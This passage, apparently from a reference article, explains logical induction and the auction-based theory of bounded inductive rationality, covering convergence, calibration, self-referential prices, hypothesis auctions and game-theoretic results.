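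By step 4, the large trader can never win more than $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. Suppose some trader on the list exploited the market. A copy of it with a suitable budget would also make unlimited profits, and all the other traders together can lose only a finite amount, so the large trader would make unlimited profits too. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader exploits the market.

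### Omniscience in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and prove that ten others follow.

One of the ten is that the prices end up obeying the laws of probability. The price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and earn 20 cents on every swing. The price of every theorem tends to $1. If it stayed near 95 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to publish the theorem and then buy a share a day, earning about 5 cents on each. Similar arguments show that the price of every refutable sentence tends to 0, and that if two sentences exclude each other, the final price of their disjunction is the sum of their final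 prices.

The final prices are therefore the credences of a logically omniscient agent. A bounded agent approaches them but never has them all, and no program could. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If only provable sentences must have probability 1, formulas can define the probabilities, but no program can compute them.

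The price of a sentence that is neither provable nor refutable settles strictly between 0 and 1. "Peano arithmetic never proves a contradiction" is such a sentence, so even in the limit the agent remains uncertain whether the arithmetic it relies on is consistent.

A simple program can eventually give every theorem credence 1 by starting every sentence at 0 and changing this to 1 when it finds a proof. Before it found a proof of p10, its credence in p10 would be 0 whether or not p10 was true. Logical inductors are more interesting because they often give theorems high credence long before the deductive process outputs them.

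### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Suppose a fast program can generate an endless list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, although their proofs may be enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 as n grows. If that price were below 95 cents infinitely often, even a trader that could list the theorems but not prove them could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents of profit and start again.

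Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program, prg, whose output is always 0, 1 or 2. For each n, running prg long enough proves the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Once n is large enough, the agent gives the nth sentence a high price by day n, even though the run may take far more than n days. They compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. After Hardy had verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, he had reason to trust the next ones before checking them.

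The agent may still doubt the general statement that prg always gives 0, 1 or 2. If this statement is not provable, its price settles below 1, however many instances the agent confirms. Some philosophers and logicians want a reasoner to become certain of the statement in such cases. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

The agent also learns how sentences are related. It may have no idea whether prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2, but the prices of the three possibilities on day n add up to almost 1 once n is large. More generally, the prices come to respect any fixed kind of linear relation between truth values that a fast program can list. Good had treated coherence as a goal that an agent pursues as it discovers logical facts, and a logical inductor provably gets close to it for such relations, often before the facts themselves are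 available.

In the chain example, let φₙ be the sentence "if p₁ and the n − 1 conditionals up to pₙ are all true, then so is pₙ". A program can quickly write down these sentences, and each is a tautology. The agent's credence in φₙ on day n therefore tends to 1, so it learns to recognize quickly where a chain leads. But the theorem doesn't establish whether this starts with chains of ten links or ten billion.

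### Calibration and chance-like sentences

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the sentences it gives a credence near 0.8 are true, and likewise for other values. A reasoner can easily fake this. If too few of its 80 per cent predictions come true, it can raise the share by giving a credence of 0.8 to some sentences it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger property, which holds for any method of selecting sentences that a trader could use, including one that depends on the reasoner's credences. If the gap between the average credence and the share of truths among the selected sentences converges, it converges to zero.

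The gap does not always converge. Suppose one sentence depends on whether a remote digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A reasoner that cannot predict these digits should give every sentence a credence of 1/2. After a block of a billion true sentences, its average credence is far below the fraction of sentences that were true, and after a longer block of false ones it is far above. For such sequences the theorem guarantees only that the gap returns arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. A separate theorem shows that the prices still tend to 1/2 if no efficient method can predict the digits.

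The same group of results covers the example of the 7s. If no selection method available to traders picks out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of each new sentence tends to 10 cents, which gives Savage's bettor the commonsense credence of one in ten. This assumes that the digits are hard to predict, which seems true but nobody has proved.

### A sentence about its own price

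Because arithmetic can describe programs, the agent also has prices for sentences about its own prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, χ is true and a trader can profit by buying it. If the price is 60 cents, χ is false and a trader can profit by selling it. If a trader could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would balance the market.

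Continuity removes this problem. A continuous trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the condition as limiting how precisely traders can see the prices, since a small enough price change hardly affects their trades. If the agent faces a new sentence of this kind every day, the prices of these sentences tend to 50 cents. Each price may be slightly above or below 50 cents, and the side it falls on determines whether the sentence is true, but no trader can respond sharply to such a small difference.

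In the paradox of the knower, the sentence G leads to a contradiction if an agent makes certain natural assumptions about its own knowledge. A logical inductor can express similar sentences, and it avoids contradiction by giving up exact self-knowledge. If the price of φ is well inside the range from 60 to 70 cents, the agent learns to be almost certain that the price is in that range. If the price is extremely close to 70 cents, the agent may not know whether it is above or below 70. A logical inductor therefore knows its current beliefs only approximately, whereas an SL7 agent knows its beliefs exactly but one step late.

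Logical inductors also come to trust their later credences. On the assumption that its credence in φ will be above 0.8 a year from now, the agent's current credence in φ is at least about 0.8. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theorem-prover from proving that whatever it proves is true, but it does not rule out this kind of trust, which is approximate and concerns credences rather than proofs.

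### Traders in place of inference rules

The agent has a language, but the part of it that sets prices has no fixed inference rules. Traders do the work that rules do in Konolige's model. Suppose that A and "A implies B" each cost 90 cents and B costs 50 cents. A trader sells one share of A and one of "A implies B", buys one share of B, and has $1.30 left over. Its shares then have the following values:

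| A | B | What it owes on the two shares it sold | What its share of B is worth | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $2 | $1 | $0.30 |
| true | false | $1 | $0 | $0.30 |
| false | true | $1 | $1 | $1.30 |
| false | false | $1 | $0 | $0.30 |

The trader gains at least 30 cents in every case. Its gain is guaranteed until the price of B reaches 80 cents, the lowest credence that the laws of probability allow. This trader applies a version of modus ponens for credences. Another trader might apply the fallacy of inferring A from B and "A implies B". It would lose its budget on cases where B is true and A is false, and then hardly affect the prices.

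The agent can therefore learn which patterns of reasoning to rely on, including some that are reliable but not sound. It still depends on ordinary inference rules, because the deductive process needs them to produce theorems. The program with the ten sentences can show how it reached p10, but a price of 97 cents contains no record of the argument behind it.

### No guarantee for any particular day

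A logical inductor remains a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price on the 23rd day to 0. The criterion thus allows an agent to believe anything about p10 for the first million days. The convergence theorems have the same weakness, since they imply that the prices eventually become accurate but not how soon. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimates of how much computation it will need for a task.

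The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It has to simulate more and more traders and check their combined order against all the relevant combinations of truth values, whose number doubles with every additional atomic sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its agent is bounded only in the sense that it does a finite amount of work each day. Considering only faster traders, such as those that take time proportional to n², would allow quicker agents, but they would learn fewer patterns.

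A logical inductor also spreads its computation over everything that traders might bet on, rather than selecting what to work on. Elga and Rayo's Watson, by contrast, directs his attention to the sentence he has to bet on.

Researchers have nevertheless found the criterion useful as a definition of good credences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies it to programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that the other program will cooperate. It either finds the proof or doesn't, so if both proofs are too long, it treats an opponent that almost certainly cooperates the same as one that certainly won't. A logical inductor could give "the opponent cooperates" a credence that changes as more theorems become available. The agent would still need a way to choose an action based on this credence.

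### Why good credences are not enough for choosing

An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor's prices can keep choosing a worse action. Suppose the agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and early traders have pushed up the price of "if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent takes the $5. "I take the $10" is now false, and in logic a conditional with a false first part is true. The traders who bought the conditional therefore win their bets, and the agent has no reason to choose differently next time.

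Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that the approach fails because of such claims about actions the agent does not take. An agent could test these claims by occasionally acting at random, but Oesterheld et al. do not want a theory of rationality that requires randomising. Their theory starts from decisions instead of credences.

They also describe a problem showing that omniscience is not even a consistent ideal for an agent that makes choices. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it would take. If it knew it would take the first, the second would be worth 1, so it should switch. If it knew it would take the second, the second would be worth 0, so it should switch back. Therefore no agent can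 both know everything about this problem and choose the better option.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, an agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, it sees a finite set of options, chooses one, estimates that option's reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the rewards of options the agent did not choose.

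A hypothesis is a program that, in every round, recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to take the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised.

A boundedly rational inductive agent, relative to a given set of hypotheses, meets two conditions:

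- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** For every hypothesis in the set, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or its record at the times of rejection falls without limit.

An agent that keeps rejecting an attractive promise must keep testing it and find it false.

In a series of bets on π, each round offers a choice between a remote binary digit of π and a known amount x that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. It always keeps this promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits, it earns 0.5 on average in its tests, so its total reward exceeds its total promises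 by a growing amount, and the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same holds for any promise below 1/2. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 1/2, and by the first condition its average reward must keep up with them. It can do this only by taking the digit in nearly all rounds where x is below 1/2 and the known amount in nearly all rounds where x is above 1/2.

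### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its account balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so each hypothesis gets further chances. In one scheme they suggest, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

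The problem with the two options that depend on the agent's own choice shows how this works. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the certain option and promises 1/2, and the second recommends the other option and promises 1. Once the first has 1/2 in its account, it can keep winning, because it pays 1/2 and gets 1/2 back each time. The second can win only when it has saved more than 1/2. Each time it wins, it spends everything and receives nothing, because the option it recommends pays only if the agent does not take it. It then has to save up again from a shrinking allowance. If the agent tests it in round 1,000, the next test comes around round 7,400 and the one after that around round 55,000. The tests never stop, but they become so rare that the agent's average reward tends to 1/2.

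The accounts resemble the traders' budgets in logical induction, but a hypothesis gains or loses money only when the agent has acted on its advice. A false claim about the $10 note therefore cannot persist by keeping the agent from taking the note. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises its true value eventually wins an auction, and the agent then takes the note and learns what it is worth.

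### What these agents achieve

In the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of the rewards it could have guaranteed itself, if a fast program can identify an option in each round with a guaranteed minimum reward and compute that minimum. An agent that can always decline to bet and keep its money will therefore not lose money on average to someone who offers it a series of bad bets. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards only look random to an agent with limited computing power. If a fast program can compute their average rewards, the agent learns to do at least as well as it would by always taking them.

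The auction takes a moderate amount of computation compared with logical induction. If all hypotheses run within some time limit, the auction's running time need only exceed that limit by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The auction can't in general run within the limit itself. If it could, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1, and the agent would reject it again and again without ever testing it.

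To apply the theory to the chain example, let the agent choose in every round between a guaranteed 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the last link of a new chain is true. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 1 is always right, so the agent comes to take the bet in nearly every round. It may do so without believing p10 or any other letter of the chain, because the criterion applies only to choices and estimates. If the agent only ever faces one chain, the criterion allows either option.

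Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a game between two of these agents. In the long run, each agent averages at least the reward it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice, whatever the other does. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this guaranteed reward, there are two agents that meet the criterion and settle arbitrarily close to that pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays each player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents can therefore learn to cooperate, although each aims only at its reward in the current round.

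### Remaining objections

The theorem about games shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but not that two agents built with the auction would cooperate. The proof uses agents designed to follow the desired pattern and to test hypotheses only in rounds where the other player punishes them. The theorem also allows many worse outcomes, so the criterion alone predicts little about how two agents that satisfy it will play.

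As in logical induction, the guarantees concern only the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this and argue that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on an open conjecture today. Their agents also learn only which choice brings the highest reward in the current round and ignore how it affects later decision problems, so they are a poor model of anyone who has to plan.

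Not requiring agents to randomise is more controversial. A common standard in learning theory is to minimise regret, the difference between the agent's reward and the reward the best option would have given. Agents that randomise can meet this standard in many settings where others can't. Oesterheld and colleagues reply with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first option. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more.

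| Policy | Reward | What the other option would have paid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the first option | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| always the second option | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Minimising regret leads to the policy with a third of the reward, whereas their own criterion favours the first option. Many philosophers would object that the second option gives at least as much reward as the first, whatever the prediction.

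The theory lacks much of what logical induction provides. An agent can meet its criterion without having any credence in p10, let alone credences that become coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could require both good choices and coherent credences. They also conjecture that a logical inductor with some added randomisation could be used to build agents that meet their existing criterion.
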